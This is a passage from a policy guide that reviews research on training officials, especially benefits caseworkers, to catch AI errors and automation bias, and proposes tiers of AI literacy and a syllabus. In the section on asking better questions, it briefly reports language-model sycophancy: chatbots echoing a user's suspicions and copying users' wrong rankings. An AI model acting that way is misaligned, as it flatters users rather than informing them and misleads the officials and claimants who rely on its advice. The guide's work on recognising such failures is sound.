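A course can explain to a caseworker how to override a score and record her reasons, but it will change little if she lacks the authority to do so or believes her employer does not want her to object. The employer is responsible for removing those obstacles.

**Rejecting good advice.** A course made up entirely of AI failures might lead caseworkers to reject sound advice. Gosciak and colleagues caution that warnings about a chatbot's limits can also reduce trust in its correct suggestions. The reviewer in the earlier example got 86 of 100 decisions right. If a course made her more suspicious, and she caught three more errors but rejected eight more sound recommendations, she would get 81 right. A course could guard against this by showing caseworkers how often a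 tool is right, and for which kinds of file, and by letting them practise on sound advice as well as errors.

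## Whether training makes people better at catching AI errors

Training can make people better at catching AI errors, but in experiments the improvement has been small or limited to one kind of error. Researchers have tried warnings, lessons about AI, practice with feedback and deliberate exposure to failures. Most tested students, online workers or doctors, in simulations or on invented cases. None of the trials described here measured how officials handle real casework.

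To find out whether a course works, researchers have to compare people who took it with similar people who did not, and measure how both groups respond to right and wrong AI advice. Most of the trials do not fully meet both requirements.

### Warnings about automation bias

A short explanation of automation bias can reduce one kind of error. Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested this in a flight simulation (*Automation bias and errors*), and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full figures.

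The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when to press a button. It was usually right, but it failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always correct. Before the test, each student received one of three briefings.

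| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and the map | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and people who use such aids tend to make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Students who learned about automation bias followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups. The gap between the top and bottom rows is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a briefing. But these students still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

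The order to check had no significant effect on its own, and showing the word "Verify" next to every instruction made no difference either. The first result suggests that an office that writes "always verify AI output" in its guidelines also needs to tell staff what goes wrong when they don't.

Working in pairs did not help either. But the two people in each pair worked on the same simulation, and only one of them pressed the buttons, so the result doesn't show that the AI Act is wrong to require two separate confirmations of a facial recognition match.

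Students missed an average of 1.85 out of 6 events when the aid gave no prompt, and no briefing reduced that number. A wrong instruction at least gives people something to check. Likewise, a warning about bias may make a caseworker read a high-scoring file more carefully, but it cannot help with the low-scoring files she never opens.

Skitka did not report whether the students who learned about bias also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions. They could easily avoid that mistake, because one look at a gauge showed whether an instruction was correct. A caseworker has nothing so reliable to check a score against, since payslips may be missing and the claimant may have misunderstood the form.

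Ten years later, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, because the warning reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in both experts and beginners, so a manager should not exempt senior staff from training because of their experience.

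### General lessons about AI

Much of the training that governments offer is about AI in general. The evidence that such lessons help people catch errors is weak.

Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, gave people without technical training different tutorials before they made decisions with a model's help. Some tutorials helped people who were good at the task rely on the model more appropriately, but the tutorials had little effect on how people who were bad at the task relied on it. This fits the evidence that people need to know a job well before they can judge advice about it.

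Raising people's AI literacy is easier than improving their decisions. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training, and 133 others had a different lesson. The role-play group rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 in the other group. The difference is almost 0.6 standard deviations, but the scores are only self-ratings.

Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 after the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the other lesson. A general fall in trust is not necessarily an improvement. The researchers thought it might have happened because both lessons discussed AI's limitations.

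Two further studies are about AI knowledge that people already had. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to avoid its advice. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

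Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied the advice that people received, but they could not randomly assign how much people knew about AI. Someone who knows a lot about AI may also have more education or a technical job, and either could explain why they handle advice differently. The study therefore cannot show that a short course gives people just enough knowledge to trust a machine too much.

*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In the study, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They did better than usual but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

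This too is a correlation. Learning about AI may make people overconfident, or confident people may rate their AI skills more highly. Either way, an employer should not assume that the employee who knows most about AI is the best at noticing when it is wrong.

### Practice with feedback

During practice, trainees find out straight away whether they were right, which rarely happens in daily casework. Practice can make people somewhat better at a task, but it can also make them reject more advice than they should.

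*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) reports three experiments, each with 480 online workers in the United States. The workers had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had only imagined their stay. People find this difficult, while the researchers' models were right more than 85 percent of the time.

In the first experiment, some workers read guidelines on how fake reviews differ from real ones. Others practised on ten reviews, guessing whether each was fake before seeing the right answer, the model's prediction and the words that had influenced it most. One group did both. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

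All the trained groups got about 60 percent right and did better than the untrained group, but the training explained only about 3 percent of the variation in scores (η² = 0.033). Only two of the five types of training, the guidelines and the practice on ten randomly chosen reviews, made a statistically significant difference.

Trainees rated the training more highly than their results justified. Almost 74 percent called it useful. That figure was about 90 percent among those who had both guidelines and practice, although their improvement was not statistically significant. An office that chooses a course by trainee feedback could easily pick the wrong one.

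In the third experiment, the workers also saw highlights on the words that the model weighted most heavily in each test review. Training again improved their scores, to about 70 percent with the most helpful highlights. Differences in training explained about 5 percent of the variation in scores (η² = 0.049).

Neither experiment shows whether practice helps people catch a machine's errors. The workers did not see the model's predictions during these tests, and the model happened to be right about all ten practice reviews. They learned to do the task itself, with the model's help. A similar course might make caseworkers better at assessing claims, which would indirectly help them judge scores, but it would give them no practice with wrong scores.

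*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) directly tested whether practice helps people spot AI errors. Its 234 participants also judged hotel reviews, first alone and then with an AI system's advice and highlighted words. Some practised on eight reviews, saying whether the advice was right, correcting the highlights and getting immediate feedback.

The researchers expected the practice to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Instead, people relied less on the system overall and underestimated how good it was. The researchers suspected that seeing the system's weaknesses early on had discouraged people from relying on it, and that some people also overestimated their own ability.

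The choice of practice cases probably contributed. The advice was wrong in half of them, whereas Lai and colleagues found that a model of the same type was 91 percent accurate on the same collection of reviews. Anyone who took the practice cases as typical would have thought the system was right only about half the time.

Such distrust could lead to more wrong decisions in a benefits office. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 files, and a course makes a caseworker reject a quarter of its advice at random. She would correct 5 errors but reverse 20 correct decisions, leaving 65 right instead of 80.

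Using a realistic share of errors in training would take too long. If a tool is wrong in 2 percent of files, trainees would need to read 250 to come across five errors. It is more practical to include extra errors, tell trainees that the set is unusual, and give them the tool's actual error rate. The study by He and colleagues did not test whether that would prevent excessive distrust.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

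People may take the possibility of failure more seriously after they have experienced one. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, and later excluded one for not following instructions.

The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They first spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they learned to work with an automated aid that raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of them, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training. After each training unit, an experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults.

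They then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled most of the 14 faults correctly, but it missed two and misdiagnosed the last one.

| Error in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had also seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

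Experiencing a failure worked better than hearing about one. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference for the first missed fault is too large to put down to chance.

The benefit did not extend to the other kind of error. About three-quarters of the students in both groups followed the wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not looked up all the information they needed, but about one in five had looked it all up and followed the diagnosis anyway. A supervisor who checked only whether staff had opened the right documents would miss people like them.

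Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students who had seen these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. But they did not check the system more often while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became more careful about the kind of failure they had seen.

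A course for benefits staff should therefore include each kind of AI failure they might meet. A caseworker who practises only on scores that are too high may still miss a faulty claim with a low score. Practising on scores that are too high or too low might not help her notice that a chatbot's summary leaves out the claimant's letter.

The students who had only heard a warning did almost as well as the others on the second missed fault. One failure during the test had apparently made them more careful. Caseworkers can learn this way only if they find out about failures. In the simulation, a missed fault soon pushed the readings far outside their normal range, but a faulty claim with a low score may go unnoticed for years.

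The researchers did not report whether seeing the aid fail made students reject correct diagnoses, but it did make them check more. While the aid reported no fault, students who had seen it miss faults looked up information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the others. The extra checking may be worthwhile in a spacecraft, but a caseworker with ninety seconds per file could not check a third more information, however well trained she was.

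### Doctors who had already had AI training

The trials closest to an official's work with a chatbot tested doctors. Like a caseworker, a doctor has to assess a case from written information and judge whether a fluent recommendation is right.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) describe their randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training, far more than most officials get, on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

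Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual sources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three doctors who did not know which version each participant had received then scored the answers, including the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

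| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with the AI training | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Doctors without it | Not tested | Not tested |

After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 76.1 percent of cases, down from 90.5 percent.

The training did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. Using ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70 percent of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average also includes three cases in which both groups got unchanged advice. If the errors affected only the other three, doctors lost about 28 points on those.

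But the trial cannot show what the training achieved, because it did not test doctors without the training, so the bottom row of the table is empty. If untrained doctors would have scored 85 percent with unchanged advice and 60 percent with the errors, the training cut the damage by more than half. If they would have scored 85 and 73 percent, it made no difference. If they would have scored 85 and 80 percent, it increased the damage, perhaps by giving doctors too much confidence in ChatGPT.

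The researchers' entry in a trial registry, *Trust or Verify?*, gives their aim as measuring the extent and patterns of automation bias. They did not set out to fill in that row, so finding out whether a 20-hour course is worth the money requires a different trial.

The 14 points also combine the harm done by wrong advice with the lack of good advice. In three cases, one group received ChatGPT's original recommendation while the other received a wrong one. A doctor who recognised the error and worked out the case alone could still score lower than a colleague who had a good recommendation to build on. Qazi and colleagues would have needed a third group without AI to separate the two effects.

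These results are easy to misread. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice from the Saudi university KAUST for a talk about this research, describes the 14 points as a drop compared with doctors who had no AI help, but the comparison group also had ChatGPT. The notice also credits an AI literacy course with improving diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points.

That figure comes from another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All 58 doctors who completed the trial had training in AI, and the researchers varied only whether they could use a language model. Doctors with the model scored 71.4 percent and those without it scored 42.6 percent. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points. The gain came from having the model, but a ministry that read only the notice might expect a training course to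 produce it.

The language model by itself scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Some doctors may have rejected good recommendations, and others may have asked poor questions or ignored useful parts of the answers. Whatever the reason, their training had not taught them to get the most out of the model.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also found mixed results. In the study, 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. They then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. The second time, 65 students did better, 26 did worse and 94 did neither.

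Students whose accuracy rose or fell said the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy stayed the same said it had. They apparently noticed that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. All of them had attended the lecture, so this study also does not show whether the lecture helped. A caseworker who remembers being persuaded by a chatbot could treat that as a reason to check its source, but not as evidence that it was right.

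### Adding information on the screen

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried a different way of helping trained doctors. They gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models.

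Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered both sound and faulty recommendations, so the gain already accounts for any sound advice that the information led doctors to reject.

The word "Verify" did not help Skitka's students. It appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so they could not use it to decide which ones to check. The traffic light could help people decide what to check, and a benefits office could try something similar by marking scores based on old or incomplete data. The office should not assume that a second model will catch the first one's errors, since models trained on the same past cases may make the same mistakes.

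All 72 doctors had AI training, so this trial doesn't show what the training contributed. It found that better screens can still help people who have taken a course, so an employer need not rely on training alone.

### Teaching people to ask better questions

A chatbot's answer depends partly on what its user writes, so training can also improve the advice. Language models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. If the caseworker tells the chatbot that a claimant has probably lied about moving house and asks for its opinion, it may repeat her suspicion in more convincing words.

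In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness in a survival situation, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after training in how to write prompts. The training had two versions, one general and one about sycophancy.

After the training, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often, so its advice improved. But errors that people introduced into the conversation still appeared in the results. Koyuturk and colleagues concluded that prompting skills and AI literacy may not be enough, and that the systems' design also has to change.

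Younger users can also learn to be more demanding. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), some middle-school pupils attended a short workshop before using a language model for science problems. They accepted fewer prompts that lacked necessary details than pupils who did not attend, and asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was likely to produce an inadequate answer.

However, they were not reliably better overall at telling well-specified prompts from poor ones. Some of the change may have been a general reluctance to accept prompts. Similarly, in He and colleagues' experiment, practice made people more sceptical but not more discerning.

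Prompting lessons help officials mainly when they use chatbots. A caseworker can ask a chatbot for the facts on both sides or leave her own opinion out of the question, but she has no prompt to reword when a risk model has already scored the file.

### How long the effects last and whether they transfer

A certificate is usually valid for years, but the researchers often tested people within hours of training them. Skitka's students started the simulation straight after their briefing, Lai and colleagues' online workers completed everything in one session, and Bahner's students trained with the aid on the day of the test. These results show how people perform soon after training, and the effect may be much smaller after six months of handling routine files.

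It is just as uncertain whether training transfers to another system. In the spacecraft simulation, experiencing missed alarms did not make students more careful about wrong diagnoses from the same aid, so they are unlikely to apply the lesson to a completely different tool.

Lai and colleagues' work shows how knowledge of a model can become useless when the model is used on different reviews. All the hotels in their study were in Chicago, and their model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, because people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of a specific place. But a real guest reviewing a New York hotel might mention Chicago to compare the two trips, and anyone who had memorised the rule would wrongly judge that review fake.

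A caseworker who has learned how her office's model usually behaves could have the same trouble once the supplier retrains it. Learning to trace a score back to the original documents would probably be useful for longer, but none of these trials tested that.

The evidence differs by type of training:

| Training | Do people accept fewer errors? | Do they reject more good advice? | Does it last? | Does it transfer to another system? |
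|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about automation bias | Yes for wrong instructions, no for missed events | Not reported | Tested only in the same session | Not tested |
| General lessons about AI | Perhaps, if they are already good at the task | Possibly, because trust can fall | No evidence | No evidence |
| Practice with feedback | Not clearly, though they may get better at the task | They can rely less on AI without becoming more discerning | No evidence beyond the short term | Doubtful if they memorise one model's habits |
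| Experience of failures | Yes at first, for the kind of failure they have seen | Not reported | Tested only on the same day | Unlikely, given the results within one system |
| Long AI course for doctors | Unknown, because all the doctors took it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lessons in prompting | The AI copies fewer of their own errors, but some remain | Possibly | No evidence | Not tested, and of little use with risk scores |

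The best-supported choice for a benefits office is to explain automation bias and then let caseworkers experience each kind of AI failure on files like their own. Both methods reduced some errors compared with other instruction, and both are cheap to try. None of these trials combined them, and the evidence comes from students monitoring gauges and alarms, so the office should treat its course as an experiment.

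It could run that experiment properly by using real past cases, as in the Colorado trial, and drawing lots to decide which caseworkers take the course first. Testing both groups on the same files after the first group takes the course, but before the second does, would provide the comparison between trained and untrained staff that is missing from the doctors' trial.

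## Choosing whom to train and what to teach

Before the benefits office can run such an experiment, it has to decide who should take the course and what the course should cover. It would do better to start from its own systems and work out who needs to know what. If it starts from a catalogue of courses, it will probably give everyone the same general one.

*Aan de slag met AI-geletterdheid*, the first of two guides from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), sets out a four-step, multi-year plan for AI literacy. The employer identifies its AI systems, their risks and the people involved, then sets goals, carries out the training and evaluates it. The authority wants the organisation's leaders to adopt the plan, fund it, put someone in charge and schedule progress reports. Both guides date from 2025, before legislators relaxed the AI Act's general literacy duty,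 but the steps are still sensible.

### Listing the systems and the people

The association of Dutch municipalities, VNG (2025), advised its members to start by listing their AI systems and organising AI literacy. The list may be short. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), a study by the Netherlands Court of Audit, found that many government organisations used AI but that each had a limited number of systems. The numbers have probably grown since.

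Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says the register of personal data processing that organisations keep under the GDPR is a good starting point for finding out which AI systems they use. The register will miss some of them, because some staff use chatbots that their employer never bought and suppliers add AI features to software that an office has used for years. The office therefore also has to ask its staff and suppliers.

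It should also list some systems that are not legally AI. Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the AI Act's definition, as van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues explain in *Veelgestelde vragen Generatieve AI compliance*, a set of answers for Dutch ministries. Suppose one office's score comes from a statistical model and another's from rules set by policy staff, who add ten points for moving house and twenty for a missing payslip. A caseworker looking at a score of 82 has much the same problem in either office. The data protection authority also considers AI literacy desirable for some of these simpler systems.

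Next, the office lists who deals with each system. The template from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior includes people who work with a system, approve it, buy it or supervise it. For the risk score, the list might include 40 caseworkers, two team leaders who approve investigations, an analyst who sets the threshold and the manager who signed the contract. If a company does the first check of claims, its staff belong on the list too.

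The list should also include the clerks who handle objections. They may never see the score, but they reconsider decisions that began with one. If they don't know a score was used, they cannot ask whether the caseworker relied on it too much.

Both the authority and the ministry recommend measuring what staff know before training starts, the authority with a survey and the ministry with a self-assessment. Either can show who has never heard of the scoring system, but people are poor judges of their own skill with AI. The office would learn more about its caseworkers by testing them on a few old files with known outcomes.

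### Sorting people by the consequences of their use

In its brief of August 2026, the think tank interface proposes three tiers of AI literacy:

| Tier | Who belongs in it | What they should learn | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All relevant staff and contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, their main risks and where to report problems | Awareness training or a similar measure |
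| L1 | People whose job requires them to use AI | How their systems fail, how to check the output, how to write prompts and when to escalate | Training on each system, with written reasons for the choice |
| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to notice malfunctions, gradual changes and bias, and when to intervene | An assessment of competence and the person's oversight role, reviewed at least yearly or when the system changes |

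The tiers are cumulative, so someone in L2 also needs everything in L0 and L1. A person's tier depends on what they do with AI, not their rank or technical background, so a director who only reads reports may need less training than a junior caseworker.

The data protection authority wants more knowledge where the risk is higher and adjusts the content to a person's role, rather than using fixed tiers. In one of its examples, a university lecturer who prepares teaching material with generative AI needs to understand how the tool produces information and that this information may be biased or false. The university's personnel staff need to know more because they use a profiling test to admit students to a prestigious programme, and a mistake could deny an applicant a place.

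The WRR's test was whether someone's use of AI affects citizens' lives. All three approaches would put a caseworker who uses risk scores in the most demanding group, but they can place other officials in different groups.

Suppose a municipality uses a model to advise on permits for dormer windows. Building permits are not one of the AI Act's high-risk areas, so the permit officials would probably fall into interface's L1 tier. But if they follow bad advice, a family may lose the extra bedroom it planned, so the officials would need a licence under the WRR's test.

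The WRR's test is harder to apply than Interface's boundary, because almost any public job affects citizens somehow. For example, if a receptionist's translation tool gets an appointment date wrong, someone can miss a meeting. Interface's boundary also matches the AI Act's requirement that competent people oversee high-risk systems.

An employer can combine them by using the legal category as a minimum and then asking, for everyone else, what would happen to a citizen if this person accepted a wrong output and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it. The receptionist's mistake is annoying but easy to correct, whereas the permit official's may stand unless the family objects, so the official should train with the reviewers.

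For the benefits office, this produces four groups:

| Group | Examples | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Receptionist, payroll staff | Know which AI tools the office uses, what they may not enter and whom to ask |
| Users whose mistakes are easy to correct | Press officer | Check generated text before using it |
| Reviewers of advice about citizens | Caseworkers, objections clerks | Catch wrong advice and accept right advice in files like their own |
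| People responsible for a system | Purchasing manager, analyst, team leader | Find out how often the system is wrong and for whom, and change or stop it if necessary |

Interface's L2 covers both reviewers and the people who buy high-risk systems. They need equally thorough training, but on different subjects.

The second guide, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Building AI literacy* (2025), recommends concrete and measurable goals. An office could easily choose a measurable but unhelpful goal, such as having 90 percent of caseworkers finish a course by June. The goals in the table are harder to measure, but they describe what the office wants from the training.

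If there is too little money to train everyone at once, the reviewers and the people responsible for high-risk systems should be trained first. The second guide gives priority to the highest-risk systems, and the ministry's template begins with priority groups.

### A clerk, a manager and a supervisor of agents

The clerk handles objections, and when a man whose payments the office has stopped sends a twelve-page letter, she asks a chatbot to summarise it for the committee that will hear his case. Under interface's rule, someone whose job depends on a chatbot belongs in L1, while someone who uses one occasionally needs only L0. If the clerk summarises two letters a month this way, she might be placed in L0 and receive only awareness training.

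But what happens when the chatbot fails matters more than how often the clerk uses it. If the summary leaves out the man's strongest argument, the committee may never consider it. He could lose his income because of one such omission, so the clerk should train as a reviewer even if she rarely uses the chatbot.

She also needs to recognise when a new use of the chatbot falls under different legal rules. Summarising a letter may count as preparatory work, but asking whether the man is entitled to benefits probably does not. Van Ham and colleagues give a similar example of someone who has a tool for drafting replies to job applicants and also uses it to judge them. An organisation that lets a general chatbot come to be used for high-risk purposes can become legally responsible as its provider, which brings many more duties. Vlam, the Dutch government's own chat tool, is not designed for high-risk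 use, and the ministries that use it have to prevent such use.

Interface places the purchase of high-risk tools in L2, and the data protection authority recommends specialist training for buyers. Both are right to include buyers, because the manager who buys the scoring system makes some decisions that no caseworker can correct later. If he accepts a system that performs badly on self-employed people, 40 caseworkers will have to deal with its errors.

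He needs to ask the supplier how often the system is wrong, which claims the supplier used to measure this, and whether the results differ between groups of people. He also needs to work out how many flags the office will receive and whether his staff have time to read them. He does not need to practise on dozens of files.

Van Ham and colleagues recommend a contract that requires suppliers to report new or changed AI features in time, and to introduce them only after the customer agrees. Such a clause also helps with training, because the office can show caseworkers what will change before the new version arrives instead of leaving them to find out from unexpected scores.

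Someone who supervises AI agents may not see much of the work until it is finished. In its second guide, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises organisations to record how autonomous each system is and to pay more attention to AI literacy for the more autonomous ones. If an agent decides whether to change someone's benefits, its supervisor belongs in L2. If it only collects payslips and enters the amounts, the system may not count as high-risk, but a wrong amount can still lead to a wrong payment. The WRR's test would therefore cover the supervisor in both cases.

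Besides setting limits and reading the agent's record, she should learn how to stop the agent, how to undo its actions and what a spot check can miss. Suppose the agent makes 400 changes a week and 4 of them are wrong. If she checks 20 at random, she has about a 19 percent chance of seeing any of the errors. She could also check every change that cuts a payment by more than €100, since errors in those do the most harm, or require the agent to wait for her approval before making them.

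### What a reviewer should be able to do

A syllabus should describe what people can do, but some statements that begin with "you can" don't describe a useful skill. Kennisnet's *Raamwerk AI-geletterdheid voor het po en vo*, a framework for Dutch schools, includes, at the basic level, being able to explain that an AI system's results depend on its data. That is worth knowing, but a caseworker could explain it perfectly and still fail to notice that a score is wrong.

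Someone who reviews AI advice about citizens should be able to do five things:

| Ability | Practice task |
|---|---|
| Read an error rate | Calculate how many of the system's flags are right and how many wrong claims it misses |
| Spot a case outside the system's range | Find the unusual claims in a set of mostly ordinary files |
| Check a generated source | Compare a chatbot's answer with the rule or letter it refers to |
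| Override the system and record why | Decide a file against the advice and write a reason that a colleague can check |
| Escalate a pattern | Notice that several errors have something in common and report them to the right person |

All of this assumes that she already knows the benefit rules, so new caseworkers should learn the job first.

A case is outside the system's range if the system was trained on few or no cases like it. If the model learned from people with a monthly salary, its score for a self-employed hairdresser may mean very little. The same applies to someone just back from abroad with almost no Dutch records, or to a claim under a rule that changed last month. The caseworker should recognise that such a score is weak evidence and rely more on the documents, even if she cannot prove the score wrong.

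The practice set should contain mostly ordinary files, so that trainees don't learn to call everything an exception.

Checking a source means confirming that it exists and that it supports the claim. Suppose a chatbot tells a caseworker that claimants must report a change of address within seven days, and cites a local rule. She should open the rule, find the relevant passage and check that it applied on the date of the move. The chatbot may have used an old version, and the current rule may allow four weeks.

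To catch omissions, the objections clerk has to start from the man's letter. She could mark each argument in it before reading the summary, then look for each one in the summary. This takes longer than reading the summary alone, and a course could usefully teach her that for a short letter it may be quicker not to use the chatbot at all.

Van Ham and colleagues point out that whether a summary is good enough depends on the difficulty of the text, the prompt, the model, the user's knowledge, the purpose of the summary and what the user does with it. A summary that is good enough for deciding which colleague should handle a letter of objection may be useless for deciding the objection itself. Trainees could practise by judging the same summary for both purposes.

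When a caseworker overrides a score, she needs to give a more specific reason than "I disagree with the system". She could write that the March and April payslips match the income on the claim, and that the system had not received the April payslip. A colleague can check that, and the analyst can find out whether other payslips are missing. The caseworker should sometimes practise writing down why she followed the system's advice, too, and if her only reason is the score, she hasn't finished her review.

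A single wrong score may be bad luck, but if four of the week's wrong scores concern people whose partner has recently died, the system may be mishandling a change in the household. The caseworker needs only to collect the file numbers, note when the problem started and send this information to someone who can investigate the cause. Trainees can practise with 30 files in which a few errors share a cause, without the trainer telling them that there is anything to find.

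The course can teach these abilities by briefly explaining automation bias and then having staff practice on each kind of failure. These methods have the best evidence.

### A lesson on reading an error rate

For this lesson, the trainer describes an invented office that receives 10,000 claims a year, 2 percent of which are wrong. The system flags 80 percent of the wrong claims, but also 10 percent of the sound ones. The trainer asks how likely a flagged claim is to be wrong.

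The 80 percent in the question makes it tempting to answer 80. But that figure is the share of wrong claims that receive a flag, while the question is about the share of flagged claims that are wrong. Trainees can find the answer by counting claims:

1. Two percent of 10,000 is 200, so there are 200 wrong claims and 9,800 sound ones.
2. The system flags 80 percent of the 200 wrong claims, which is 160, and misses the other 40.
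3. It also flags 10 percent of the 9,800 sound claims, which is 980.
4. Together that makes 1,140 flags, of which 160, or 14 percent, are right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Trainees who like formulas can use *p* for the share of claims that are wrong, *h* for the share of wrong claims that the system flags, and *f* for the share of sound claims that it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

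p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

With these figures, that is 0.016 divided by 0.114, or 14 percent.

The trainer then asks what the caseworker should do with a flag. A flag is useful because a flagged claim is seven times as likely to be wrong as the average claim, but 86 percent of flagged claims are still sound. If the office withholds money as soon as a flag appears, it will withhold it from 980 people with sound claims and 160 with wrong ones. A caseworker who understands this will read the file first and, if something is unclear, ask a neutral question.

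Of the 8,860 claims without a flag, 40 are wrong, or about 1 in 220. The absence of a flag is therefore fairly good evidence that a claim is sound, but if a payslip plainly contradicts the claim, the caseworker should believe the payslip.

In the second part of the lesson, trainees change one figure at a time. If 10 percent of claims were wrong instead of 2 percent, the same system would produce 1,700 flags, and 800 of them, or 47 percent, would be right. A supplier that tested its system on claims with that higher error rate could honestly say that almost half of its flags were right, even though only about one in seven would be right in this office.

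This part is particularly useful for the purchasing manager. Suppose he can choose between two improvements to the system. The first makes it flag every wrong claim, which raises the share of flags that are correct from 14 to 17 percent. The second halves the false alarms, from 10 to 5 percent of sound claims, which raises that share from 14 to 25 percent and cuts the number of flags from 1,140 to 650. At 20 minutes per flag, the second improvement saves more than 160 hours a year, though the system would still miss 40 wrong claims.

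He should also be careful with accuracy figures. The system in the example classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 claims correctly, which makes it about 90 percent accurate. A system that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate, even though it would miss every claim it should flag.

Finally, the trainer asks where the figures came from. An office that has only investigated flagged claims can count the 160 and the 980, but not the 40 that the system missed, so it cannot know that the system catches 80 percent of wrong claims. To estimate that, someone has to check unflagged claims too. A random sample of 200 unflagged claims would contain only about one wrong claim on average, so the office needs a much larger sample.

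A caseworker can compare the calculation with her own work. She would expect about 7 of 50 flagged claims to be wrong. If she has found errors in 35, the figures are out of date, she received an unusual set of files, or she has been agreeing with the flags too easily. She should mention it to her team leader whatever the reason.

The lesson should end with trainees reading a real or realistic flagged file. By then they know that such a file has a 14 percent chance of being wrong, but they still have to read this one to find out whether it is.

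### What existing material leaves to the employer

An employer does not have to invent all its training, but much of the available material serves another purpose.

The template from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior is the most useful for organising a programme. It has seven phases, from preparation to redesign, and sorts people by risk and responsibility. It also recommends training "AI champions" to help colleagues in their own teams. The ministry warns that a one-off course on the opportunities and risks of AI, or on writing prompts, is not enough. Each organisation has to set learning goals based on its own risks and roles, though the ministry has a separate document on levels, roles and learning goals.

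The government's digital academy, RADIO, offers courses instead of a plan. In *Leren over AI*, a talk about the academy's work, van den Hoogen (2022) cited the WRR's first recommendation, that government make learning about AI an explicit goal. The academy has since opened its online courses to everyone, according to *RADIO Learning Platform Now Available to All* (Digital Government, 2024). Open access is convenient for a small municipality or a contractor, but a course for everyone cannot include practice on one office's scoring system.

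Officials who need something more specific can consult an online overview of AI courses for civil servants. Digital Government's *AI training programmes* calls the overview a first step towards showing what is available. To choose between the courses, an office can ask each provider which of the five abilities participants will practise and on what kind of cases.

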